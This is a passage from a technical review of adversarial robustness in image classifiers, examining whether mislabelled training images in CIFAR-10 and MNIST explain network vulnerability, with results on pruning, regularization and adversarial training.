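For the last column of the table, Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label. Even then, every CIFAR-10 test image was at least 0.098 away from the nearest training image with a different label. That distance is about 25 times the budget of 0.004 at which 10% noise gave 80% error, so attacks in the injected-noise experiments probably couldn't reach mislabelled training images either.

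The same test shows that CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the conditions of Sanyal and colleagues' Theorem 1. With about 270 wrong labels, 40 or fewer balls would have to cover the data for the theorem to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every image is vulnerable. At the usual perturbation budget, two images in the same ball differ by at most 0.031 in any pixel value. When the training images were given random labels, the closest two with different labels were 0.125 apart. Random labels differ for nine pairs out of ten, so very few training images can share a ball. Covering the 50,000 training images alone would take nearly 50,000 balls.

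If mistakes in the original labels cause much of the vulnerability, each mistake must affect a network's predictions far beyond the mislabelled image, as Paleka and Sanyal suggest it does.

The result depends on how we measure distance. Under the maximum norm, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance if it has a sharp edge. Under the Euclidean norm, Yang and colleagues' measurements imply only that differently labelled CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.21 apart, while Sanyal and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 1.0. The true Euclidean distances are probably much larger, but the table does not show this.

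Paleka and Sanyal compared distances within and between CIFAR-10 classes under both norms. They found that images of different classes are not much farther apart than images of the same class, and took this as evidence against Theorem 1's assumption that each ball contains only one class. This finding and Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the classes are well separated can both be true. Images of different classes are far apart compared with the perturbation budget, but so are most images of the same class, so small balls contain only one class mainly because they contain only one image.

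### The same labels with very different robustness

A classifier can fit all the recorded labels, including the wrong ones, without being vulnerable near the training images. Differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are at least 0.212 apart in the maximum norm, so a nearest-neighbour classifier using that norm gives the same answer everywhere within 0.106 of each training image. That radius is more than three times the usual perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that when classes are separated in this way, an accurate and robust classifier exists.

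By training networks on the test images, they also showed that neural networks can represent such a classifier. On the CIFAR-10 test set, one network reached 100.00% accuracy, and 99.99% under attack at a budget of 0.031. Only about one image in 10,000 failed under attack, so the network had robustly fitted nearly all of the 54 labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as wrong. The result does not show how the network would perform on images it had not trained on.

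In their other experiments, Yang and colleagues measured performance on new images. They trained the same network with several methods, some of which fitted as many labels as ordinary training did. The table gives results for the smaller MNIST network and for CIFAR-10, at the usual budgets and under the multi-targeted attack.

| Dataset and training method | Training labels fitted | Adversarial error on test images |
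|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 100.00% | 52.7% |
| MNIST, locally linear regularization | 100.00% | 9.5% |
| MNIST, robust self-training | 100.00% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 100.00% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, locally linear regularization | 100.00% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 99.84% | 57.9% |

Locally linear regularization encourages the loss to change almost linearly around each training image. The version of robust self-training used here minimizes a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss under attack.

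Robust self-training fitted all but at most three of MNIST's 60,000 training labels, allowing for rounding. If about 90 of the labels are wrong, it fitted nearly all of those too, yet its adversarial error was only 3.0%. Architecture also affects vulnerability. With ordinary training, the larger MNIST network fitted every label too, but its adversarial error was 18.7%, about a third of the smaller network's. A network can therefore fit MNIST's wrong labels and still be much less vulnerable than ordinary training makes it.

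The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. Locally linear regularization fitted every label and lowered the error from 100% to 85.4%. Adversarial training lowered it much further but left about 80 training images unfitted. The audit's rates imply that most workers would reject the labels of only about 110 training images, choosing another class or none, so adversarial training may have avoided fitting many of the clearest mistakes. But it still fitted almost all the labels, and the network's scores around the test images were on average about 16 times less steep than after ordinary training.

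These comparisons do not show what correcting the labels would do under ordinary training. Ordinary training may turn a wrong label into a much larger region of error than the other methods do. If so, a few wrong labels could considerably harm an ordinarily trained network, even though a better training method can fit them safely.

### Removing examples and retraining

Sanyal and colleagues argue that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a network robust. They add that networks in practice are much more vulnerable than memorized noise can explain, but they did not test this by removing the wrong labels from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and retraining.

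*Less is More* (2018) "sanitizes" training sets by discarding outliers. One method finds the outliers using a network trained on standard, idealized examples. Where no such examples exist, another method trains a network on the whole dataset and discards the examples with high training error. The study compares networks trained with and without the outliers, measuring their accuracy and the size of the perturbations needed to fool them. The second measure avoids the ceiling. However, the study assumes that every training example is genuine, so it tests the effect of unusual examples rather than wrong labels.

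Adversarial pruning removes training examples until differently labelled ones are at least a chosen distance apart. Yang and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, methods such as nearest neighbours approach the best possible robustness after pruning. For these methods, pruning is a natural remedy for label noise because it separates mislabelled examples from the correctly labelled ones around them. But at the usual perturbation budget, it would remove nothing from CIFAR-10, not even the mislabelled images, because differently labelled training images are already far enough apart.

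*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that robust features are harder to learn, so training examples are more likely to differ in how much they contribute to adversarial training. Lee and colleagues say that deleting hard examples makes an adversarially trained network more robust. However, such a gain would not show that wrong labels were responsible, because if CIFAR-10 has about 270 wrong training labels, they could make up at most 2.7% of any 10,000 deleted images.

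When Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 easiest training images, accuracy under attack declined steadily during training. Random labels on the 5,000 hardest images made little difference. They explain that deleting a hard image can stop the network from relying on fragile features, but changing its label does not. This suggests that correcting labels would do little to make an adversarially trained network more robust if annotators make most of their mistakes on hard images.

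The best available evidence about ordinary training comes from an experiment by Paleka and Sanyal that added human labeling mistakes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 labels with about 4,500 such mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the official labels. The official training labels probably contain only about 270 mistakes, so removing them should also make little difference.

This inference fails if the first few hundred label errors cause most of the vulnerability, leaving few images for later errors to make vulnerable. But random errors at the same rate made the network clearly less robust, so many images were still safe with the official labels. Existing label errors therefore probably explain a small part of ordinary networks' vulnerability on CIFAR-10. The argument is weaker for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the audited error rates are about ten times higher.

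There is no clean estimate of how much of the vulnerability on any of these datasets label noise explains. One obstacle is that automatic methods for finding harmful examples do not reliably distinguish wrong labels from rare images. Li and colleagues review several substitutes for the memorization score that require less computation. One counts how often a network misclassifies an example during training. Its ranking of examples closely matches that of a measure that requires retraining many networks (the correlation is 0.85), but the count is high for both mislabeled and rare images.

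A clean estimate would therefore require people to check the training labels. Researchers could then train the same network on the original and the corrected labels and compare the two at small perturbation budgets. CIFAR-10 is a poor choice because, at the audit's rates, workers would agree on a different class for only about 90 of its 50,000 training images. With 10,000 test images, a measured error near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point, which could hide a small effect. CIFAR-100 would be better, since workers would agree on a correction for about 1,600 of its training labels.

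### The errors that remain after adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks still make many errors under attack. In Yang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the multi-targeted attack was 49.7%, at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The current record may be different.

Wrong test labels account for very little of the remaining error. A network with 49.7% accuracy under attack misclassifies about 5,030 of the 10,000 test images. The 54 labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as wrong can explain at most 1.1% of those errors. Even all 275 flagged images, most of which the workers judged to be correctly labelled, would make up about 5.5%. The flagged images' share would grow as networks improve, and could reach 14% of the errors at 80% accuracy under attack.

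The audit covers unperturbed images, so it does not show how many test images become ambiguous after an attack. To measure this, researchers would have to ask people to label the perturbed images that fool the best networks.

A large part of the remaining error comes from a failure to generalize. Under PGD, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly but only 43.5% of the test images. Memorized wrong labels could contribute to this gap, but changing the training method can narrow it without changing any labels. When Yang and colleagues trained a network with TRADES, adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the gap from 43 to 26 points and raised test accuracy under PGD from 48.6% to 52.3%.
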